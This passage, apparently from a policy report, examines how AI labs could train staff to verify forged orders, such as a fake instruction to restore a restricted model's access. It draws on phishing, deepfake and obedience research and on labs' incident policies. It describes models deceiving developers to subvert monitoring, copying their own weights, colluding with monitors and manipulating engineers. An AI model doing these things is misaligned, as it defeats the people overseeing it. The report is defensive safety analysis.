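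All five people worked outside the State Department. Fortune (2025) reported that the department warned every embassy and consulate on 3 July, more than two weeks after the account appeared. A lab would face the same difficulty if a stranger posing as the lab's head of safety wrote to an outside evaluator. None of the messages would pass through the lab's systems, so the lab would depend on the evaluator to report them.

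In February 2026, a hacking group posed as a senior Anthropic employee and emailed an AI policy analyst at a US think tank to ask for feedback on the military use of Claude, according to a CNN report cited in *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says* (Stan, 2026). The security company Proofpoint tracks the group as TA419 and links it to China based on its malware, servers and choice of targets. China has long denied carrying out such operations.

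In July, the group sent emails in the names of other real people, including Lynne Parker, a former senior White House technology official. The first emails invited experts to join an invented policy panel or help with a Senate report. Later emails carried malicious files or tried to obtain passwords. The hackers wanted access to the experts' Microsoft 365 accounts, according to *China-Linked Hackers Impersonate AI Experts to Target US Policy* (Mascellino, 2026).

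One of the targets was Alex Engler, a former White House official who now runs a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. He said the email in Parker's name "felt slightly, nebulously off", and he discovered the deception after checking with others in the field, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese hackers impersonated ex-US official to steal emails from AI experts* (2026). Fewer than ten people received the July emails, so an organisation can't count on a colleague having already reported the same message.

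In May 2024, a Chinese-speaking group used a free email account to send malicious emails about AI to fewer than ten people connected with one leading US AI organisation. Axios' *Artificial intelligence experts are under cyberattack* (2024) reports the campaign but does not name the organisation.

Neither campaign tried to change a decision about a model. But a stolen mailbox would be a good starting point for someone who wanted to, since it would provide a genuine address, examples of the owner's writing, and details of current work. Ordinary email was enough to get the experts' attention, so a lab that prepares only for cloned voices and faces would miss the method that attackers have used against its field.

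### The job interview before the Binance theft

The largest theft of the group involved a different sort of authority, that of a job interviewer. Hackers stole about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance on 29 October 2026. They used a fake job interview, a tampered developer tool and one of Binance's internal AI tools, according to *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026). *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that the hackers were North Korean and that the interview was with a software engineer. Binance said the hackers had spent months working their way into its systems (Slashdot, *Binance Says Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews*, 2026).

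An interviewer has no power over a candidate's current employer but has a good deal over the candidate, who wants to please and expects to follow instructions. Candidates also tend to keep interviews secret from their employer, so an engineer who noticed something odd about one would find it awkward to tell the security team at work. Fraudsters posing as interviewers therefore didn't have to ask for secrecy, as other fraudsters did.

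A rule about confirming orders would probably not have stopped the first step of this attack, because nobody at Binance appears to have received an order to confirm. *Binance details how a fake job interview led to a $6.3B crypto heist* (Betz, 2026) describes an attack that went through an employee's compromised computer and later an internal AI tool. At an AI lab, an attacker who controls an engineer's computer may be able to instruct the lab's own agents without deceiving another person. Drills for forged messages don't close that route, so a lab has to close it with technical limits on what the agents may do.

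### Telling real voices and faces from fakes

Engler, the Ferrari executive and the Arup employee all reported a feeling that something was wrong. But experiments suggest that people have little of this instinct for training to build on, at least when they have only the recording or image to go on.

*People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) found that when people compared a real voice with its AI clone, they judged the two to be the same person about 80% of the time. When asked whether a recording was real or artificial, they correctly identified the AI voices only about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

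An older but broader summary, *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024), pooled results from 56 papers and found that people judged whether material was fake with an average accuracy of about 56%. The margin of error ran from 49% to 62%, so the average was not reliably better than guessing. Accuracy was somewhat higher for audio (62%) than for video (57%), images (53%) or text (52%). Many of the studies used fakes made with tools that are now several generations old.

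People sometimes doubt real voices as well as trusting fake ones. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) found that listeners judged 58% of cloned voices to be human, and only 62% of real ones. If a lab's staff received 1,000 spoken orders, ten of them forged, and judged them as those listeners did, they would doubt about four of the forgeries and roughly 376 genuine orders, so their doubt would be almost no help in identifying the forged ones.

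An engineer on a night shift could find a fake voice easier or harder to detect than participants in a laboratory study do. Participants usually hear short clips of strangers, whereas the engineer may have spoken to the head of safety every day for years. But participants know that some of the recordings are fake, while the engineer has no such warning and is thinking about the model.

Training helps a little. In the studies that Diel and colleagues pooled, aids such as practice with feedback or assistance from AI raised average accuracy to about 65%. In *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (2025), Gray, Davis and colleagues gave people about five minutes of instruction on typical flaws, such as odd hair or the wrong number of teeth. Untrained people with ordinary abilities correctly identified 31% of the artificial faces, so they accepted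 more fakes than they rejected. A trained group identified 51%. Even super-recognisers, people with an exceptional memory for faces, reached only 64% after training.

That is a good improvement for five minutes of training, but it is a poor basis for deciding whether to reconnect a dangerous model. The improvement also depends on flaws that the makers of image generators are trying to remove. Training may make people too confident in a voice or face that passes inspection. The Arup employee stopped doubting after seeing what looked like his colleagues on a screen.

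The engineer needs to know whether the head of safety has authorised the restoration, and can't determine that from the sound or style of the message. Even a perfect detector of AI-generated material wouldn't settle this, because a person can type a forged order without using AI, and the real head of safety might ask an AI assistant to draft a genuine one.

### Nurses and an unknown doctor

Two hospital experiments tested what people do when a telephone caller claims authority and nothing in the caller's voice suggests the claim is false. In *An Experimental Study in Nurse-Physician Relationships*, Hofling, Brotzman and colleagues (1966) had an unknown "Dr Smith" phone 22 nurses on duty in hospital wards. He asked each one to give a patient 20 milligrams of a drug called Astroten and said he would sign the paperwork when he arrived. The box label gave 10 milligrams as the maximum daily dose.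 Hospital rules also prohibited such orders by telephone, and the drug was not on the ward's approved list.

Twenty-one of the 22 nurses began to follow the order. An observer stopped each of them before she reached the patient, and the capsules contained only sugar. When the researchers described the situation to other nurses, 10 of 12 qualified nurses and all 21 students said they would not give the drug.

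A tabletop exercise could leave the same gap between what an engineer sincerely promises and what the engineer does.

Eleven years later, Rank and Jacobson (1977) found nearly the opposite in *Hospital Nurses' Compliance with Medication Overdose Orders*. A caller again ordered an overdose by telephone, but the drug was Valium, a sedative the nurses knew well, and they were free to talk to colleagues before acting. Only two of 18 nurses prepared to give it as ordered. The caller used the name of a doctor on the hospital's staff, which ought to have made the order more persuasive than one from a stranger.

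The comparison can't show which change mattered more, because Rank and Jacobson altered the drug, the caller's name and the opportunity to consult, and nurses' attitudes towards doctors may have shifted over the decade. Both studies were small. Still, compliance fell from 95% to 11% within one profession, a much larger difference than any of the detection studies obtained by teaching people to look for flaws. This suggests that obedience depends heavily on what people know about the request and whether they can ask someone about it.

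The engineer in the running example is closer to Hofling's nurses on both counts. Nobody else is awake, and the engineer may not know why the investigators cut off the model's access or what the model might do if it regained it. OpenAI's staff had a similar gap in knowledge when the lab resumed its tests in July. Before any drill, a lab could help the engineer by writing down the reason for each restriction where the model cannot change it, and by always keeping a second person on call.

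### Practising a check by a second route

These findings suggest a drill in which staff practise out-of-band verification and spend little time judging whether a request looks genuine. The engineer would phone the head of safety before restoring anything. The kind of request should trigger the call, whether or not the message seems odd, because a good forgery may raise no suspicion. If the engineer can't reach the head of safety or another authorised person, the model stays disconnected until one of them confirms the order.

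This kind of drill also makes genuine orders easier to deal with. The engineer responds to genuine and false orders in the same way, so the lab can mix realistic false orders with true ones and count how often people check before acting. Staff can pass by making a call that may take two minutes, without becoming more suspicious of their managers. An order to restore access can nearly always wait that long, but the engineer could obey an urgent order to stop a model immediately and check afterwards.

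Phoning a superior at night to ask whether they meant what they wrote is awkward, which is a good reason to practise it. The Ferrari executive began his question with an apology, "Sorry, Benedetto". Leaders should take part too, because an engineer who gets an irritated reply during the drill will be less willing to call next time. Leaders also need to practise explaining why they gave the order, since "yes, that was me" would not reveal that a model had misled them.

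The support for this kind of training is indirect. In the fraud cases, independent checks exposed impostors, and the hospital studies suggest that people resist bad orders more often when they understand the orders and can consult someone. Neither tested whether rehearsing a check makes people more likely to carry it out months later, when the message looks ordinary.

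## What AI labs have promised and rehearsed

In December 2023 OpenAI promised to rehearse for AI emergencies, preferably at least once a year. Anthropic made a similar promise without a timetable. OpenAI gave rehearsals a lower priority in April 2025, and by July 2026 Anthropic's main safety policy no longer included its promise. Neither company appears to have published the results of a rehearsal.

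Both made these promises in frontier safety policies, which set out how developers will test for dangerous abilities and what they will do if they find them. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later counted twelve developers with such a policy. The policies deal mostly with the time before an emergency. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) compares them with the four phases of China's emergency framework (prevent, warn, respond and recover) and finds that they closely match the first two. A false order to restore a model would arrive during the respond or recover phase.

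### OpenAI's yearly drills

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the Safety Advisory Group would call for drills, with a recommended minimum of one a year, and a separate Preparedness team would manage them. OpenAI wanted staff to build "muscle memory" for fast-moving emergencies by working out and practising default responses. It also wanted to test those responses against "the pressures of our business or our culture".

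Both ideas apply to the engineer in the running example. With a default, the engineer already knows what to do when the head of safety doesn't answer the phone, and needn't work it out alone at night. A good forger would also use commercial pressure. A message like "The launch is at nine and the customer is already complaining" makes restoring a model's access sound like ordinary helpfulness, and a drill without that kind of pressure would be too easy.

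The commitment was weak. The yearly minimum was only a recommendation, OpenAI's leaders had the final say on whether to hold a drill, and the company did not name a particular scenario or promise to publish what it learned.

### Tests with employees as the targets

The same framework contained something closer to a test of manipulative messages. OpenAI then tracked persuasion as one of four main categories of risk, and included deception and social engineering, which means tricking people into giving up access or information. To illustrate how it might score a model, OpenAI sketched several tests on its own staff:

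- A model writes a phishing email, and OpenAI counts how many employees enter their login details on a fake site.
- An internal version of ChatGPT has instructions to hide backdoors in the code it writes, and OpenAI checks whether employees run the code.
- A model tries to persuade employees to copy the company's model weights, the files that contain a trained model, to a new location.

In another test, a model would submit subtly dangerous research proposals to a biology laboratory to see how many the laboratory approved. OpenAI described all of these tests as illustrations and wrote the letter X in place of percentages, so they are not evidence of how its staff behave.

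If OpenAI had run these tests and no employee had copied the weights, it would have had trouble telling whether the staff were careful or the model was unpersuasive. To learn how careful its staff are, a lab would have to send the same messages to trained and untrained employees. The tests would also have been more realistic than most drills, because employees would have had to believe the requests were genuine.

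OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The new version covers only severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and OpenAI decided that persuasion did not meet its criteria. It planned to deal with persuasion through other measures, such as banning the use of its products for political campaigning and investigating influence operations. Those measures protect the public but have little to do with a model that persuades one engineer to copy its weights.

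OpenAI kept some of the concern under other names. It listed "Undermining Safeguards", which includes deception and collusion with the models that monitor other models, as a research area, and it mentioned social engineering as something a model might do during a long attack. But it dropped the tests on employees that it had sketched. In September 2025, by contrast, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the abilities covered by its Frontier Safety Framework, though its concern was large-scale misuse, not pressure on its own staff.

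### Why OpenAI turned to red-teaming

OpenAI's 2025 framework mentions drills only once, in the list of changes. There, OpenAI wrote that it would "deprioritize" them in favour of "a more durable approach of continuously red-teaming" and assessing its safeguards.

There is a reasonable case for this. Staff may have forgotten a yearly drill by the time they need it, and half of them may have changed jobs. A red team that attacks the safeguards all year finds out whether they work now. Red-teaming has also become much faster. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that an automated system had matched or beaten the best human attempts in all 24 comparisons on its filters against biological weapons requests. The system took one or two days, while the human competitions had run for weeks or months.

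But those tests target software, so a red team can confirm that a monitor raises the alarm without learning what people do next. OpenAI's alert of 27 June 2026 worked, but the on-call staff let the run continue. Better red-teaming of the monitor would not have changed that. A drill might have, if it had taught the staff what the agents' message board could lead to, but nobody can tell from the record.

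OpenAI's 2025 framework includes something close to a drill, though it doesn't use the word. Among possible ways to check that human oversight works, OpenAI listed studies showing that people with the right expertise "reliably understand and act on monitor flags before significant harm occurred". A lab could run such a study by giving on-call staff a mix of real and staged alerts and recording what they did. Adding a staged message from the head of safety dismissing an alert would test this report's scenario. OpenAI offered the study as an example and did not commit to running it.

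The framework also calls for several people to approve changes to critical infrastructure. If restoring the model in the running example counted as such a change, the engineer could not carry out the order alone. Requiring several approvals would probably protect the lab better than any amount of suspicion, provided the other approvers check the order independently, since a forger who can write to one engineer can usually write to the others too.

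### Anthropic's promise to run exercises

Anthropic was more specific about what it would practise. In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in May 2025, the company promised to develop procedures for incidents. Its three examples were pausing training because a model had become too capable, responding to a security incident involving model weights, and dealing with a severe weakness in a released model, if necessary by restricting access to it. The company also wrote, "We will run exercises to ensure our readiness for incident scenarios", but did not say how often.

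None of the three examples involves a false message, but one would be easy to add. Each requires someone to tell someone else to stop or restrict something, so an exercise could include a false second message that cancels the first. Without it, staff would practise carrying out orders but not checking them.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, does not include the promise. The older policy had seven commitments on internal governance, and the other six remain in some form, including the post of Responsible Scaling Officer and protection for staff who report violations. Anthropic describes the new governance commitments as "similar to those in our previous RSP". Its list of changes does not mention the exercises.

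The promise probably disappeared in version 3.0, which Anthropic (2026) called a comprehensive rewrite in its history of the policy. The changes it lists for later versions are narrower and concern other matters. The company's main reason for the rewrite was competition. Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses to make its models safe while less careful developers carry on, the less careful ones will set the pace and the world may be less safe. That argument about pauses is hard to apply to exercises, because a company can practise its emergency procedures in an afternoon without falling behind its competitors.

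The new policy also weakens an outside check. Roughly once a year, Anthropic commissions a third party to review whether it has kept the policy's main procedural commitments. Under the old policy, the reviewer could have asked for evidence that the exercises took place, but the company could comply with the new one without holding any.

Anthropic's public safety roadmap, updated on 19 October 2026, contains no goal for incident exercises. Anthropic may still rehearse without having promised to, and it says a separate compliance framework, published in December 2025, covers how it responds to safety incidents. The roadmap's goals include keeping central records of all critical AI development and using AI to search them for worrying behaviour by people or models. After a drill, observers could use such records to reconstruct who did what and when.

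In another project on its roadmap, Anthropic has started signing all its internal token traffic (the text that models read and write) and has built a prototype that checks whether an output came from a particular model. This could help staff confirm that nobody has altered a model's report on its way to them. The engineer could not use it to check whether the head of safety had sent an order, and the public roadmap, parts of which Anthropic has redacted, sets no goal for authenticating instructions from people.

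### How the promises compare

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI do not appear to have published a comparable promise to rehearse incidents. The table lists the older and newer policies of OpenAI and Anthropic in separate rows because the policies changed more over time than they differ between the two companies.

| Lab and date of policy | Exercise promised | Scenario named | Frequency | Results published |
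|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2023 | Safety drills | None specifically for drills | At least yearly, as a recommendation | None known |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | None; drills "deprioritized" | None | None | None known |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Exercises for incident scenarios | Pausing training, a security incident involving weights, a severe weakness in a released model | Not stated | None known |
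| Anthropic, July 2026 | None | None | None | None known |
| Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI | None known | None known | None known | None known |

The empty last column is the most serious gap for anyone trying to learn from the labs. Even a short account of what went wrong in an exercise, such as a wrong phone number or two people who each thought the other could approve a restart, would help other labs more than a promise to hold an exercise.

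### Exercises that have taken place

The US government ran the best-documented exercises involving AI companies. In 2024, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps companies and public bodies defend their networks, held two tabletop exercises on AI security incidents. Microsoft hosted the first in Virginia in June, with OpenAI among the participants, and the data company Scale AI hosted the second in San Francisco in September. Participants discussed how companies and agencies would share information during an attack involving an AI system. CISA used what it learned to write its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, published in January 2025.

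These exercises addressed only a small part of the problem. They dealt with communication between organisations, whereas the engineer's message appears to come from inside the lab. The playbook is a guide to sharing information and contains no measurements of how people behaved. But such exercises do introduce people to each other before an emergency. When officials ordered Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026, an employee who doubted the letter would have needed a government phone number from another source. Someone who had met the right official at an exercise might already have had one.

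By autumn 2026 the companies were also preparing for a disaster they could not keep private. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026), published by Axios, reported that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies were working through what might follow a catastrophic AI event. They thought the most likely event was a cyberattack that cut off banking, internet access, or even power and water. Many industry insiders expected a major event within six to twelve months.

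The planning included red-teaming of worst cases but focused mainly on educating members of Congress, because the companies wanted to influence the laws that would follow. That might be sensible preparation for a political crisis, but it would not help an engineer decide whether to reconnect a model. The reported scenarios include agents that break out of an internal test, so the companies are at least thinking about the kind of incident in which false orders could matter.

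The clearest recent evidence that OpenAI still rehearses is a spokesperson's statement to Curi that the company runs preparedness exercises in which "teams discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios". The spokesperson added that OpenAI does not treat these scenarios as inevitable. The wording suggests tabletop exercises rather than drills. OpenAI did not say how often it holds the exercises, who takes part, or whether any scenario includes a deceptive message. Anthropic declined to comment.

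A bipartisan bill would require a kill switch on advanced AI, according to Curi, though experts doubt that anyone could turn off every system. Labs would need a rule for who may order the switch's use and how its operators confirm that an order is genuine.

### What California requires

Since 1 January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) has required developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Three of the four kinds of incident involve actual harm, such as a death or injury after someone steals a model's weights. The fourth concerns deception and applies even if no one was hurt.

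This fourth kind covers a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring". The deception counts only if it happens outside an evaluation designed to produce that behaviour and demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". The Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

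If the model under investigation wrote the message in the running example, the lab might well have to report it. The wording appears to cover failed attempts too, so the lab could have to report the message even if the engineer phoned the head of safety and refused. If a human fraudster wrote the same message, this part of the definition would not apply, although the engineer would face the same decision. The lab would therefore have to establish who wrote the message before it knew whether it had to report it.

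A developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it, a deadline that Anthropic cited when it endorsed the bill. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Because the deadline runs from discovery, a model that successfully deceives its overseers also delays the report. Anthropic took about seven months to find one of the break-ins in its September assessment, and such a deadline would not have made it look sooner.

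SB 53 does not require a rehearsal. Large developers must publish a framework that includes how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, but they can meet that requirement with a written plan that nobody has practised. Once a company puts a promise in its framework, it can face financial penalties for breaking it. If the company makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

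Anthropic welcomed this effect in December 2025, writing that the law would ensure transparency commitments "can't be abandoned quietly". The *Responsible Scaling Policy* remained voluntary, and Anthropic removed its promise of exercises without mentioning the removal in the list of changes. A promise in the compliance framework would have been harder to drop. The risk is that companies respond by promising less, since they can't break a commitment to run drills if they never make one.

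### What the EU Code asks for

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. The safety chapter sets deadlines for a first report to the authorities, which run from the moment a company becomes aware that its model was involved in a serious incident:

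| Type of incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying its own weights out of the company | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The company must then update the report at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and send a final report within 60 days after that.

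The Code has no equivalent of California's clause on a model that deceives its developer. If a false message persuaded an engineer to reconnect a model, and the model then copied its weights to an outside server, the five-day deadline would apply to the breach. If the engineer almost reconnected the model but didn't, the lab would probably not have to report it. But near misses are the incidents a lab could most easily turn into drills, since nobody has been hurt and staff are still there to explain what nearly went wrong.

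Signatories must also assess four specified risks, including harmful manipulation, which OpenAI had removed from its own framework three months earlier. They should also red-team their security. This could include sending false orders to their own staff, but the Code does not specify this, nor does it require a drill for the people who decide whether to stop or restore a model.

The deadlines are still a good reason to practise, because two days is very little time to work out what happened, decide which rules apply and agree on a report, especially if investigators suspect that some of their messages are false. Both sets of reports go to the authorities, so other labs may never learn from them. In September 2026 OpenAI was still working on a formal policy for reporting serious incidents to the public, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

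### Evaluators inside the labs

Since October 2026, some outside evaluators have worked inside the companies they assess. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. These organisations work within an agreed scope and publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

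Embedding evaluators makes some impersonations harder, because staff can get to know the evaluators and a stranger writing from an outside address should stand out more. But it also makes an evaluator's identity more useful to an impostor. A request from an evaluator's internal account would arrive among ordinary work messages, and an employee might hesitate to question it for fear of seeming to obstruct an independent inquiry. A message such as "METR needs the model reconnected tonight to reproduce the failure" sounds plausible and gives an engineer a respectable reason to hurry.

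The lab can prevent much of this by writing down what evaluators may ask for and what they may order. If evaluators have no authority to restore a model, the engineer can refuse even a genuine request and refer it to someone who has that authority. Evaluators also need protection, because a model or an employee could send them a misleading summary. If false reassurance from that summary reached a published report, it would mislead people far outside the lab. Evaluators therefore need their own access to the original records and a way to reach senior staff that doesn't depend on whoever sent the summary.

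They could also fill the empty column in the table. An embedded evaluator can watch a drill without reporting to the managers being tested, and can check whether the engineer made the call or only claimed to. The evaluator could then publish how many false orders people obeyed and how many genuine ones they refused, while leaving out phone numbers and security details that would help an attacker. Anthropic's power to redact wouldn't prevent this if it is as narrow as the company says.

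Evaluators who help plan a drill know which messages are false, so the lab can't use that drill to test their reactions. People who are good at finding dangerous abilities in models may also have no experience running emergency exercises, and six people have much else to examine. Anthropic plans to publish a policy proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments can support evaluators' access, funding and independence. A right to observe incident exercises would fit naturally into that proposal, but only if the lab holds such exercises.

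## What simulated phishing tests show about changing behaviour

No AI lab appears to have published figures on how its staff react to forged messages. Many other organisations routinely collect such figures by sending their employees simulated phishing emails. A typical email seems to come from the IT department or a delivery company and asks the reader to open a link and enter a password. Employees don't know when it will arrive, and software records who clicks, who enters a password and who reports the email to the security team.

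Simulated phishing tests are the closest large-scale evidence a lab has. Thousands of people receive a forged message during ordinary work, and researchers can compare trained staff with untrained ones. But the tests mostly measure whether people click. Researchers have rarely tested how people respond to an order from a superior, which is what the engineer in the running example has. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) describes a 15-month study at a company that tried one email imitating a fraud in the chief executive's name. The email caused "unwanted confusion inside the company", and the company cancelled it.

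### How much training helped

Most of these studies test embedded training, in which an employee who falls for the fake email immediately sees a web page explaining the mistake. Lain and colleagues tested it at a large company with many kinds of jobs. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain, Jost and colleagues, 2024) then tried to find out which part of it works, also at a large company. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) tested it at UC San Diego Health, a hospital system in California. *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) tested mandatory courses that staff at a US financial technology firm took before the fake email arrived. All four studies randomly assigned people to groups and left some of them untrained.

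| Study | Staff tested | Fake emails per person | Untrained group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lain and colleagues, 2021 | 14,733 | 8 in 15 months | Half of the staff | Trained staff fell for 2,730 emails, untrained staff for 2,155 |
| Lain and colleagues, 2024 | 4,554 | 3 in six weeks | 510 people who got no training, warning or reward | Of those who failed at least one test, 0.7% of one trained group failed all three, against 7.9% of the untrained group |
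| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 19,789 | 8 in eight months | About a fifth of the staff | Trained staff clicked 1.7 percentage points less often |
| Rozema and Davis, 2025 | 12,511 | 1, within three months of the course | 462 people | 10.5% of trained and 9.8% of untrained staff clicked, which is not a significant difference |

In a test at UC San Diego Health, untrained staff who clicked on a simulated phishing email saw only an error page, while the others saw one of four training pages. The trained groups did slightly better, but the choice of email mattered far more. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a fake notice about their Outlook password, and almost 31% clicked on one about vacation policy. By the eighth month, 56% of the staff had clicked at least once, including hundreds who had avoided the first seven emails. The hospital's compulsory annual security course didn't noticeably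 help, since people who had just taken it clicked about as often as people who had taken it a year earlier.

One reason is that few people read the training pages. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and staff completed only 24% of them. People who finished an interactive version were about 19% less likely to fail a later test than people who left without finishing it. They may have been more careful to begin with, but Ho and colleagues doubt that this is the whole explanation, because those who finished a plain, non-interactive page showed no such improvement.

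In the 2021 study, the training page seems to have made things worse. Among employees who remembered seeing it, 43% agreed that it had made them feel safe. Only 151 people completed the questionnaire, so it is weak evidence that feeling safe explains the result, but interviews for the 2024 study support that explanation. Some employees thought the page was a security feature that had just protected them from a real attack. Others saw little harm in failing because they assumed that suspicious emails at work were tests. An engineer who has been through several drills could likewise assume that a real forged order was a drill, much as Mythos 5 took real people for part of an exercise.

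The same company also tried a simpler measure, a warning at the top of the email that it looked suspicious. Staff who saw no warnings clicked 3,964 times, compared with 1,427 times for a group of the same size that saw short warnings and 1,289 for another that saw detailed ones. The warnings had a much larger effect than any training page, but the company put them only on its fake emails, so some people may have learned that a warning meant a test. A lab could similarly show staff a reminder when they are about to act. For example, the screen for restoring a model's access could display the question "Have you phoned the person who gave this order?"

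The 2024 study suggests that reminders also explain most of what embedded training achieves. One group got no training page, but those who failed a test received an email, copied to their manager, warning that a second failure would mean compulsory training. This group did at least as well as the people who saw the training page. Boxes of chocolates for reporting fake emails made no difference. In interviews, even people who had failed repeatedly knew the usual signs of phishing but had not been looking for them. One of them blamed the number of emails: "It's the mass that kept from looking closer."

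Rozema and Davis found no benefit, but their untrained group had only 462 people. The margin of error on that group's click rate is nearly three percentage points in each direction, so the study could easily have missed a benefit as small as the one in San Diego. Training may have helped more with the hardest emails, but the evidence for this comes from even smaller groups. Rozema and Davis had announced in an earlier poster, *Does Phishing Training Work?* (2025), that interactive training raised reporting by 37%. In the full paper, 9.9% of the people with interactive training reported the email, compared with 8.9% of the untrained people, a gap that could easily be chance.

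The San Diego result is the best estimate of the four, because the untrained group had nearly 4,000 people and received the same emails as everyone else. A lab that trained its staff in the usual way would probably see an improvement of a percentage point or two.

It is less clear how far this applies to the engineer. The employees in these studies were mostly hurrying through a full inbox and failed to look carefully. An engineer who gets one strange order late in the evening will certainly look at it, but may feel uneasy and obey anyway, as most of Hofling's nurses did. Phishing studies provide little evidence about that risk, and none of these four measured whether anyone contacted the supposed sender to check.

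### Why other studies found larger effects

Phishing simulation training is still a "hotly-debated topic", according to *Beyond the Click* (Dawkins and Haney, 2026). Some of the disagreement arises because studies counted different things. *Informing, simulating experience, or both* (Baillon, de Bruin and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment that counted how many of more than 10,000 employees at a Dutch ministry gave away their password. Informing employees about phishing substantially reduced that number, and so did exposing them to a simulated attack, but doing both worked no better than either alone.

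In the 2024 experiment by Lain and colleagues, the training page did not significantly change how many people clicked again, but it did reduce how many went on to enter a password again. This may be because some people open a link out of curiosity and become suspicious at the login page. For the engineer, replying to the message is like clicking the link, and restoring the model's access is like entering the password. A lab that counted replies as failures would be measuring the less important action.

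Timing also matters. The fake emails in the 2024 study arrived a few weeks apart, while those in the 2021 study were spread over 15 months. Lain and colleagues suggest that alertness fades between tests, so a study with long gaps would find no benefit even if people had been more careful for a few weeks. Earlier research that Ho and colleagues reviewed found a similar decline, with scores on security quizzes rising after training and falling back within months, in one case within a single month. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues, 2025) reported a larger benefit from continuous training of more than 1,300 employees at 20 organisations over a year, and frequent reminders could be part of the reason.

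If alertness lasts only weeks, the yearly drill that OpenAI once recommended would leave staff without a recent reminder for most of the year. A practised habit, such as phoning before restoring anything, might last longer than general suspicion, but these studies didn't test that.

A company could also make its staff look better trained just by sending them easier emails. Rozema and Davis graded their test emails on a scale from the US standards agency NIST, based on how many visible flaws an email has and how well it fits the recipient's work. Click rates rose from 7% for easy emails to 15% for hard ones. *Phishing simulation exercise in a large hospital* (Rizzoni, Magalini and colleagues, 2022) found that staff at an Italian hospital were much more likely to act on customised emails than on general ones.

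Ho and colleagues raise this objection to studies that compare the same people's earlier and later results without a proper untrained group. A fall in clicks is good evidence of learning only if untrained people who receive the same emails don't improve as well. One such study is *Evaluating organizational phishing awareness training on an enterprise scale* (Hillman, Harel and Toch, 2023), which followed about 5,000 employees of an Israeli financial institution through three fake emails. *Spotlight on Phishing* (2021) also reports fewer clicks in the later phases of a long programme. It found that appeals to authority increased clicks more than other psychological tactics, which is discouraging for anyone worried about forged orders.

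*Different Seas Different Phishes* (2025), which covers 36 organisations and more than 68,000 emails, also found that results vary considerably by industry. Lain and colleagues were unsure in 2021 whether their findings would apply to companies full of specialised IT workers. The same uncertainty applies to AI labs, whose staff may recognise a fake login page more readily than a postal worker would but are not necessarily better at refusing a request from their boss.

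The most recent large study is the least encouraging about training pages in general, though it contains some useful advice about what to put on them. In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) analysed 17 campaigns sent to 19,341 university employees between 2016 and 2020. People who clicked on one fake email clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for everyone else. Most of that gap came from lasting differences between people, but Hydari and colleagues estimate that clicking and then seeing a training page raised the chance of clicking next time by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points.

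Everyone who clicked saw a page, so this figure depends on statistical adjustments and is weaker evidence than the randomised result from San Diego. The comparison between pages may be more useful. The increase almost vanished when the page combined emotional language or simple rules of thumb with a call to report suspicious emails. Pages that marked up the flaws in the email made the increase slightly larger. After a drill, it may be better to tell the engineer whom to call than to review the clues they missed.

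### How one report can protect everyone

An employee who doesn't click may have recognised the forgery, or may never have read the email. Reporting the email is clearer evidence that the employee noticed something, and it lets the security team warn everyone else. In the university study, staff clicked on 12.5% of the fake emails and reported 5.6%.

Even a low reporting rate can be enough to produce at least one report when many people receive the same message. Suppose a forged email goes to 50 people, each of whom independently has a 5% chance of reporting it. The chance that nobody reports it is 0.95^50, or about 8%, so the chance of at least one report is about 92%.

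| People who receive the message | Chance of at least one report |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 9 | 37% |
| 50 | 92% |
| 100 | 99% |

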